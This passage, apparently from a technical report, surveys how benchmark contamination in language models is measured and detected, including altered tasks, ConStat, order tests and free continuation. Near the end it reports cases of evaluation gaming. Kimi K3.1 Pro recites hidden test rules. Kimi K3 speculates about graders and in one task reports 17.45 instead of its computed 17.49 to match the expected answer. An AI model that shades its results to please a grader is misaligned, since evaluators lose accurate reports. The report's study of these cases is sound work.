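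A second model with a different cutoff provides a better control. Suppose two models both score 80% on problems from 2024. On problems from early 2025, the one whose training ended in December 2024 scores 65%, and the one whose training ended in mid-2025 scores 78%. If the 2025 problems were harder, both scores would have fallen. If many pairs of models show a drop at each model's own cutoff, exposure becomes the most natural explanation. The method depends on developers stating their cutoffs accurately, including for post-training, which can use later data than pre-training.

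### MaxxBench and the altered task

The most recent evidence on coding agents comes from MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026. It alters tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 long software tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination.

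Lo and Lo took 89 of these tasks and changed a requirement or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match, so an agent that reproduces the old solution should fail. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

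| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

They ran both sets of questions in the same test environment, so a difference in computing setup can't explain the gap in scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can change a coding agent's score by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

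Chance probably doesn't explain the drops either, although 89 tasks is a small sample. Treating each set as 89 independent single attempts gives standard errors of 6.9 points for DeepSeek's drop and 6.3 for Kimi's. DeepSeek's confidence interval then just reaches zero, and Kimi's runs from about 3 to 28 points. This calculation overstates the noise, because the agents made several attempts and the two sets contain versions of the same tasks. But the 2.5-point difference between the two drops is far too small to suggest that Kimi is more closely fitted to DeepSWE than DeepSeek is.

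Qin and colleagues conclude that these models may be overfitted to specific benchmarks, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. Each adds an unusual requirement, and if agents miss it about 18% of the time, both models' scores would fall by roughly the observed amount. The two models kept nearly the same share of their scores, as the last column of the table shows. This fits the explanation that the tasks are harder well, but it would also fit if both developers had trained towards DeepSWE to a similar degree.

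Several controls could separate the two explanations, and the published comparison includes none of them:

- **An older model.** A model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared can't have been fitted to it. If it also keeps about 82% of its score, the alterations made the tasks harder.
- **Fresh pairs.** The evaluator writes new tasks in a plain and an altered version and keeps both private. The drop between them measures what the alteration costs when neither version is familiar.
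- **The old tests.** The evaluator runs the original tests on the failed solutions. An agent that remembers the old task should often produce work that fails the new tests and passes the old ones.

The last of these looks for one particular mistake, like counting how many wrong answers on a multiple-choice test fall on the memorised letter. That mistake is weaker evidence of memorisation when the old requirement was also the obvious default, because a programmer who has never seen either version might also forget to use lowercase filenames.

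### When every model falls

A raw gap between scores on familiar and novel questions is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. The standard example is the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues. Every model scored lower on the new test set, mostly because of how the team had matched the difficulty of the photographs.

The same objection applies to GSM1k, whose makers also filtered candidate problems to match the original, though it is weaker there. A harder test would have lowered the Claude models' scores along with those of Phi and Mistral, but the Claude models did as well or better on the new problems.

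An uneven fall in scores is not proof, however, because harder questions take fewer points from a model near the ceiling. On the logistic scale that test designers often use to model difficulty, a change that lowers one model's score from 55% to 49% lowers another's from 95% only to 93.7%. A strong model can therefore seem unaffected by a change that would noticeably lower a weaker model's score. It is fairer to compare models with similar scores, and Zhang and colleagues grouped theirs this way.

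Sharma and Chopra's own experiment shows how large the gap can get when the new questions are both unfamiliar and harder. They gave five leading models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript or one of five deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the awkward languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. The models can write Python, and most human programmers would also struggle to write the same algorithms in Brainfuck, so the gap doesn't mean that 89 points of the Python score are inflated.

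### ConStat's answer to the difficulty problem

ConStat, the method by Dekoninck and colleagues that turned a raw gap of 12 points into an estimated inflation of 35, replaces the question "did the score fall?" with "did it fall further than other models' scores did?" It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 from well-known developers and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
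2. The evaluator chooses a second test to compare with the original benchmark.
3. All the reference models take both tests. The program sorts the scores on each test from lowest to highest, pairs them by rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs.
4. The curve converts the suspect model's score on the second test into an expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is the actual score minus the expected one.
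5. The program repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and questions, which gives a margin of error and a p-value.

In symbols, if $F_D$ is the share of reference models that score at or below a given level on the original benchmark, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the second test, the estimate is

$$\delta = S_D - F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

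where $S_D$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the suspect model's scores on the two tests. Suppose five reference models score 20, 35, 48, 55 and 66 on the second test, and 25, 42, 56, 62 and 74 on the original. A suspect model that gets 48 on the second test ranks in the middle, and the middle score on the original is 56. If it actually gets 64, its raw gap is 16 points, of which 8 reflect the easier original test and 8 are estimated inflation.

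The second test determines what kind of inflation the method can find. A rephrased copy of the benchmark detects a model that has learned the exact wording. New questions in the same style detect a model that has learned the particular questions. A different benchmark for the same skill can also detect a model that has learned the style, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 usable models that they had deliberately contaminated by training them on half of a benchmark. They used the other half to measure the true effect. With new questions, ConStat detected 98% of the models, compared with 70% for the best older method, even though the researchers had tuned the older method on data a real evaluator wouldn't have. ConStat's estimates followed the true effects closely (r² = 0.94). The detection rates don't show how often ConStat flags a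 clean model.

ConStat estimated that, among models from early 2024, Mistral-7B's GSM8K score was inflated by about 8 points and Llama-3-70B's ARC-Challenge score by about 7.6. The Mistral result agrees with GSM1k. The evidence on Phi-2 is less clear, because it scored 6 points lower on GSM1k, but ConStat found no significant drop when it compared GSM8K with new questions in the same style. ConStat also estimated that GSM8K scores were inflated by about 7 points for the three top 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard that listed thousands of models. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that these models were selected by score, which would make the inflation a case of adaptive overfitting.

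Phi-2 is also the best example of a misleading result. With MathQA as the second test, its GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 39 points. MathQA is multiple-choice, and the model had to answer with a single letter, whereas GSM8K let it write out its working. Dekoninck and colleagues think that Phi-2, a small model whose training had focused on reasoning, relied on writing out its working more than the reference models did. Comparing a model with others corrects for a harder second test only if the added difficulty affects them all about equally.

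Dekoninck and colleagues criticise GSM1k for having no statistical test and note that small differences between GSM1k and GSM8K could explain part of the score gaps. The second criticism also applies to their own questions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Wrong answer keys affect all models about equally, so the curve accounts for them. But the questions may be easier for GPT-4 Turbo, so they would not trust a result for that model.

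MaxxBench has no clean models to compare with. If DeepSeek's results set the expectation, Kimi's 68.0% on the altered tasks predicts a score of 82.5% on the originals. Kimi scored 83.8%, so its estimated inflation is a negligible 1.3 points. The method would also give a negligible estimate if both models' scores on the originals were inflated about equally.

### Whether rewriting a question makes it new

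Writing new questions takes a lot of work, so many evaluators rewrite old ones and hope that this cancels the effect of a leak. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways to do this. Most keep the question's meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating it into Chinese, shuffling the options or adding wrong ones. Four change the meaning, for example by applying the same concept to a practical problem.

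Earlier studies had usually checked whether a contaminated model's accuracy on the rewritten test returned to its old level. Sun and colleagues point out that this can happen by coincidence. If a clean model gets questions 1 and 2 of five right, and the contaminated model gets questions 4 and 5 right after the rewriting, both score 40%, but the new test doesn't measure what the old one did. They therefore compare results question by question with two measures:

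- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after somebody trains it on the original benchmark.

An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but can have poor resistance. Replacing a maths test with a history test might give excellent resistance but no useful fidelity.

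Sun and colleagues contaminated ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters with each of five benchmarks in two ways. For mild contamination, meant to imitate an accident, they trained each model once on the test questions mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples. For intensive contamination, they trained it three times on the test questions alone. None of the 20 methods for altering a benchmark resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged benchmark across all five benchmarks, and none combined high fidelity with high resistance.

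"Across all five benchmarks" is a demanding standard, since a method could fail it and still help on some of them. Resistance also counts every changed result against a method, including changes unrelated to memory. For example, after three rounds of training on science questions, a model may answer new science questions differently because it has learned some science or because its borderline guesses have shifted.

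Some of the models may also have been contaminated from the start. Sun and colleagues kept only models that passed three contamination checks on every benchmark, but such checks can miss leaks. Contamination is unlikely for RepliQA, one of the five benchmarks, because its questions concern invented people and places and it came out only in December 2024.

The ConStat study also suggests that rephrasing benchmark questions removes only part of the advantage a model gains from training on them. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on GSM8K. For the models whose contamination they detected with rephrased questions, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when they used new questions. Rephrasing therefore revealed less than half of the inflation, and subtracting the smaller estimate from the reported score would have left the rest in place.

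## Checking for leaked test questions

A drop in score on new questions is only indirect evidence of a leak. An evaluator can also look for the leaked text itself, either in the model's training data or in its output. These contamination checks test whether a model was exposed to the questions, but they don't show whether that exposure raised its score.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | What a positive result points to |
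|---|---|---|
| Data-overlap search | The training data | Contamination |
| Order test | The probability the model assigns to a given text | Contamination with the published file |
| Partial-prompt completion | The model's output | Contamination |
| Free continuation | The output, preferably from a base model | Contamination, usually with the answers |
| Reading an agent's reasoning | A record of the agent's work | Contamination if the agent recalls real hidden rules; at most targeted optimisation if it only speculates about a grader |

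### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the test questions. A question often appears on web pages with a different layout or with part of it missing, so evaluators usually search for a run of consecutive words from the question rather than the whole question.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked whether problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, appear in the published training data of the model OLMo 2. He searched the data for a run of words from the middle of each problem. Of the 346 problems long enough for a 15-word search, 183 (53%) had a match. Of the 219 long enough for a 25-word search, 77 (35%) had a match.

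Short runs of words can match stock phrases. Anand counted more than 6,500 copies of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in the same data, so a match on that phrase isn't evidence that any particular problem leaked. A 25-word run is very unlikely to match by chance, but 281 of the 500 problems were too short to supply one.

A search can also show where a leak came from, which is difficult with the other checks. Only about 8% of the 15-word runs occurred in a large collection of ordinary web text that Anand also searched, so most of the exposure came from data that OLMo's developers had gathered specifically for mathematics.

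A match shows that some of a question's text was in the data, but the data may not have included the answer, and the text may have come from a source other than the benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training set that includes Wikipedia will match those passages even if it contains none of the questions.

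Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public website that reports overlaps between benchmarks and several open collections of training text. Anyone can submit a new benchmark. When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to trust the developer's own search for overlaps. Oren and colleagues note that developers' filters can fail because of bugs and often cover only a few benchmarks, and that some releases included no contamination study.

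### The order test

Oren and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require access to the model's training data. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model trained on the file may have learned their order, and would then assign a higher probability to the questions in that order than in others. A model that wasn't trained on the file should show no such difference.

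The evaluator joins all the questions into one long text, records the probability the model assigns to it, then shuffles the questions *m* times and records the probability of each shuffled text. If *k* of the shuffles get a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

To see why, suppose the benchmark's makers put the questions in random order before publishing them. To a model that has never seen the file, the published order is just another shuffle. With 99 new shuffles there are 100 orders, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of getting the highest probability. So if none of the 99 shuffles gets a higher probability than the published order, p = 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p = 0.05.

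This is one of the few contamination checks with a known false-alarm rate, and it doesn't require a clean copy of the model. But with *m* shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Even a clean model may assign higher probability to certain orders, such as those that put near-duplicate questions side by side, so a contaminated model might assign a few shuffles higher probability than the published order.

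A second version of the test avoids both problems. The evaluator cuts the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each block. For block *i*, the statistic is

$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shuffled orders})$$

If the model never saw the file, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether they do. The published order now only has to score higher than the average shuffle, as long as it does so consistently across blocks.

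To see how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a small model of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer. The second version easily detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data. On one of them, it gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion; the first version would have needed some 50 billion shuffles to reach that. The second version detected none of the three sets that appeared once, but in further trials detection became reliable at around four copies.

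### What the order test assumes

The p-value is valid only if the order of the questions carries no information. In many files it does, for example because the questions are numbered or grouped by topic. Oren and colleagues ran the test on MMLU's 57 subject files with two models that could not have seen them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical literature. The test wrongly flagged at least one of these models on 14 of the files. They dropped those files and no longer treat the MMLU results as proof. Benchmark makers could solve the problem by shuffling their questions before release and saying so.

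The test also detects a leak only if the training data keeps the questions in their original order. It misses the leak if a developer shuffles the questions before training or scrapes them one at a time from different websites.

Oren and colleagues checked four public models from 2023 or earlier against eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001. They warn that this result is borderline given how many tests they ran. They reported 31 comparisons for these models, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about 3% of audits of that size.

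The order test found no significant evidence of contamination for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (p = 0.51), although ConStat estimated that the model's score was inflated by about 8 points. Both results can be correct, because the model may have seen the questions only a few times or out of order, or its developers may have trained it on similar problems. The order test result makes repeated training on the intact file less likely but doesn't distinguish between these other explanations.

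*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applies the test to the base and instruction-trained versions of each model. If only the instruction-trained version assigns a higher probability to the published order, the benchmark was probably in the post-training data.

### Completing a question from its beginning

Many companies don't let users see the probabilities that their models assign to text. An evaluator can still look for verbatim recall, where a model reproduces benchmark text that was not in its input.

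In partial-prompt completion, the evaluator gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut maths problems at 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had each model continue with its most probable words. One truncated MATH-500 problem read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B correctly supplied the missing part, which asks whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

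The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
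| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialised in mathematics, completed the text of more than half of them. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

The comparisons make this much stronger evidence than the 54.6% alone. If the problems' endings were easy to guess, Llama should have guessed many of them too. If Qwen were better at guessing how maths problems end, it should have completed some problems from LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Contamination is the only plausible explanation for most of the MATH-500 completions. Long prefixes are a major source of false alarms with this method because they leave the model less text to guess.

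MinervaMath is an older benchmark, yet the Qwen models completed only one of its 272 problems. So the age of a public benchmark is a poor guide to whether a particular model can recite it.

### From recall to a higher score

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, and Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Normally an attempt earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains from random rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama gained little or got worse.

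They suggest that random rewards bring out memorised answers because of a safety limit in the training method, which discourages moving a word's probability more than 20% above or below its earlier value. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel out. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so the net effect is to make the word even more likely. Most words in a memorised answer start out with a high probability.

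To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps and trained the models on some of them. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, rather than general mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

This experiment is less convincing than the completion rates. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and their reward gave partial credit for close answers. The proposed mechanism would strengthen anything the model is already confident of, whether it comes from memory or skill. Some of the apparent gain also came from format. An official chat template had lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the later improvement only restored the score it got without the template.

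### Letting the model keep writing

Free continuation, the method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, checks for leaked questions without showing the model any part of them, unlike partial-prompt completion, which always shows part of the question. Qin and colleagues give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary few-shot evaluation, but let it keep writing after it has answered. A base model will naturally write more questions in the same format, and the researchers check whether these are invented or come from elsewhere in the test set.

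In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, answered a question from OpenBookQA and then wrote 15 more. Fourteen of them exactly matched real test questions, including the options and the correct answer, and were in the same order as in the test file. On HumanEval, the model wrote the next four exercises with their reference solutions, including one whose description misspells "example" as "examble". MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, reproduced that exercise with the same misspelling.

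Generated text counts as a leak only if a single item contains the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing don't matter, and the options may come in any order, but paraphrases and equivalent answers don't count. On HumanEval, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works is not a match. The check excludes the question the model was asked and the solved examples in the prompt.

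Qin and colleagues tested four public base models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, on 20 benchmarks covering common sense, reasoning, code, mathematics and science. For seven of these benchmarks, the table gives the share of the test set that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
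| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

WinoGrande is an exception. Its questions come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so someone always got the *easier* cases, and the second replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced about the same share of these sentences, including the two that reproduced little else, so Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

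ERNIE's results on the other benchmarks are hard to explain without contamination. Nobody could guess hundreds of complete questions, including the wrong options, from five unrelated examples. DeepSeek's 9.1% on HumanEval amounts to 15 exercises and is probably also contamination, though on a much smaller scale.

The percentages are rough guides to how much leaked, and a figure of zero means only that this search found nothing. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more tests and, in some cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the solution, so the strict rule makes a thoroughly exposed benchmark look almost clean. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens after each GPQA question but only 256 after each MMLU question, which leaves room for just a few more questions. ERNIE's lower figure for MMLU may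 partly reflect this shorter limit.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the released weights as the state of the model at the end of pre-training, so the test questions must have been in the pre-training data. Baidu also offers the model as a starting point for other developers, whose models could inherit the problem.

### Why the Anti-Hack score is a penalty

To work out how much a score depends on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues first run the benchmark normally. They then mark every question that the model reproduced in the free-continuation runs as wrong, and keep the total number of questions the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

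$$\text{Anti-Hack} = \frac{\text{correct answers to questions the model did not reproduce}}{\text{all questions}}$$

| Model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. According to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Baidu had compared ERNIE with the same three rivals and claimed the best results for a model of its size. Baidu doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the leakage finding.

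The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for questions the model reproduced, so it doesn't estimate how ERNIE would have done without the leak. If a model reproduces a share *r* of the questions, and gets a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the others right, its reported score is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* and its Anti-Hack score is (1 − *r*)*b*. The Anti-Hack score would equal the score without the leak only if the model would have got every leaked question wrong without having seen it.

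That is implausible for OpenBookQA, where ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. The other three models reproduced none of the complete questions there and still scored between 88% and 96%. The published figures also make it possible to work out ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it reproduced and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced questions | Accuracy on the rest |
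|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% (422 of 427) | 97% (71 of 73) |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% (118 of 155) | 50% (147 of 293) |

A better way to estimate ERNIE's score without the leak is to assume it would have done as well on the leaked questions as it did on the rest. This gives 97% on OpenBookQA, so the leak may have added only a point or two. On GPQA it gives 50%, which would mean the leak added about 9 points. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on GPQA, so ERNIE's large lead there may come entirely from the leak.

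This estimate has problems too. It assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, and that ERNIE had not seen the ones it failed to reproduce. On HumanEval, it rests on only six exercises, all of which ERNIE solved. Applying the method to the other benchmarks, while leaving WinoGrande unchanged, gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would keep it in first place. That is surely too generous, because it treats nearly all of HumanEval+ as unseen. But it shows that ERNIE's fall to last place depends on giving it no credit for questions it could probably have answered anyway.

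A penalty can still be useful, because it removes the benefit of training on a test if the model then recites the test. Qin and colleagues also note that the two models with few leaks lose only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Even those losses are too large, because the average includes the WinoGrande matches, which they say aren't evidence of leakage. These matches account for more than a third of what the two models, DeepSeek and Hy3, lose.

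### Hidden rules in an agent's reasoning

An evaluator may be able to read the reasoning a coding agent writes as it works. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent can see the task instructions but not the tests that grade its work. If an agent states a specific rule that exists only in the hidden tests, it may have learned the rule in training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a November 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its Terminal-Bench attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

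Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that were absent from the instructions and from anything the agent had read so far. It found likely cases on nine of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro (14.3%) and on one of 63 for K3 (1.6%). If the two models were equally prone to this, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that it would begin by listing the instructions it had been given. This raised the counts to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and six of 66 for K3.

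One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This isn't conclusive evidence of a leak, because music textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice, and a model could produce similar ones from general knowledge. In another task, on measuring radioactivity in food, the model thought that leaving out an extra step in the calculation might be physically wrong. It left the step out anyway, citing an instruction it had never received, and its answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

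The strongest evidence comes from Schaeffer and Räuker's experiment with altered tasks. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule. A model that had made a sensible guess about an unstated requirement should drop that guess when the instructions say otherwise, but a model that had memorised the rule might keep following it.

If K3.1 Pro and K3 share the same base, the difference between them most likely arose in post-training, which suggests that the rules got in at that stage. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training. According to Moonshot, this involved substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

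It is less clear how K3.1 Pro learned the rules. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* on version 2.0 describes the benchmark as publicly available and says that some agents had found solutions on the internet. Moonshot could have collected the same material by accident, or it could have trained the model on the tasks themselves, using the hidden tests to determine the reward. Either would be contamination. Neither study estimates how many points the recalled rules added to K3.1 Pro's score, and Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

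### Reasoning about graders that don't exist

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports a similar-looking result that supports a weaker conclusion. LatchBio, which runs a set of biology benchmarks, found that the earlier Kimi K3 mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of 2,544 runs. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

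Some of LatchBio's prompts make it obvious that the task is a test, so the company compared two versions of one benchmark. The first has the agent save its answer in a file called "eval_answer.json". The second removes every mention of evaluation and grading. K3 showed this kind of reasoning in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second, so those mentions don't explain the reasoning.

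The habit sometimes affected the answer. In one genetics task, K3 calculated a top result of 17.49 but reported 17.45, the value for the answer it predicted the test's author wanted.

LatchBio identified most of these behaviours by searching for keywords. It calls the resulting rates a lower bound, because a model can reason about a grader without using the listed words. But keywords can also produce false matches. One pattern matches "required fields", a phrase that appears in the first version's instructions. LatchBio also says that other models may be just as aware of being tested but write about it less.

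Unlike K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, K3 was guessing about graders and reference solutions, some of which didn't exist, and LatchBio doesn't report that K3 recalled any real hidden rules. The results are therefore not evidence of contamination. They fit targeted optimisation, if Moonshot trained K3 so heavily towards graders that it treats every task as graded. But K3 could also have picked up the habit from reinforcement learning on many kinds of graded task, without anyone targeting a particular benchmark. The habit doesn't seem to have raised scores on LatchBio's benchmarks. Runs that contained this reasoning generally scored lower than runs without it and used about four times as many output tokens.

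## How contamination checks fail

A check for leaked questions can flag a model that never saw them or miss one that did. Measuring the first error requires true negatives, which are questions the model cannot have seen. Anand used them to audit partial-prompt completion, which tests whether a model given the start of a question writes the rest.

He ran the check on seven open models, using MATH-500 and, as true negatives, 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. Three of the models were recent enough to have been trained on the 2025 problems, so he also reports results for the 2026 contest alone, which came after all seven models.

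Anand scored the completions in two ways. Exact match requires the model to produce the exact missing words. ROUGE-L is looser and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. He flagged a problem if its ROUGE-L score reached 0.75 out of 1.

### Short endings are easy to guess

With 60% of each problem shown, the looser measure flagged 22.6% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the rate depended heavily on how much text was missing. It was 31.5% when at most eight words were missing and 5.5% when at least 25 were. For the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the rate fell to zero on these long endings. Short endings are common in MATH-500. Eight words or fewer are missing from 36% of the problems when 60% of the text is shown, and from 73% when 80% is shown.

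Exact match is stricter, but it also fails when the model is given too much of the problem. The table gives the share of problems that two of the models completed exactly.

| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
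| 80% | 25.4% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

When shown 80% of each problem, Olmo completes AIME problems about as often as MATH-500 problems, so its 11% on MATH-500 is not evidence of a leak. Across the seven models, exact match flagged 8.6% of the true negatives at this setting, and 6.2% when only the 2026 problems are counted. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to guess. At 40% and 60%, exact match flagged no true negatives for any model.

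Stock phrases accounted for 21% of the looser measure's flags on MATH-500, though Anand had predicted at least 30% before the experiment. Most of the other flags seem to come from problems whose beginning determines their end, for example when the last words restate a quantity that the problem has already defined. Removing stock phrases therefore wouldn't fix the check. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of the problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and preferring exact match.

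Wu and colleagues' main result holds up under this audit. Using exact match at 60%, they found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500.

### Calibrating against other model families

If an ending is easy to guess, models from other developers should guess it too. Anand therefore kept only the flags he calls specific, those where the model scored at least 0.75 on the looser measure and the median score of the models from other families was below 0.5.

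At the 60% prefix, this cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flag rate from 22.6% to 11.4%, and Olmo's from 8.0% to 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's remaining rate barely changed with prefix length, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% for the 40%, 60% and 80% prefixes. Guessing gets much easier as the prefix grows, so such a steady rate looks more like memorization. The smaller Qwen model showed a weaker version of the same pattern (3.6% to 6.4%), and no other model exceeded 3.4%.

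Calibration also discards problems that several model families have memorised, and here it may have discarded many. The comparison group for the Qwen2.5 models consisted of two Qwen3 models, two models that DeepSeek had built from Qwen2.5-Math, and Olmo. Four of the five are Alibaba models or derived from them, and may share some of the same training data. The 11.4% figure is probably an underestimate of how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has memorised, and the low figures for the Qwen3 models are weaker evidence against memorisation than they appear.

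### Membership inference

Membership inference asks whether a model trained on a particular text, judging from the probabilities it assigns to the words. The simplest version takes the average log-probability of a text of *T* tokens:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on, so a high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. But the model also assigns high probability to clichés it has never seen in that exact form. Better versions of this check try to correct for this by comparing the probability with another model's, or by averaging only the least probable words, on the assumption that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable ones.

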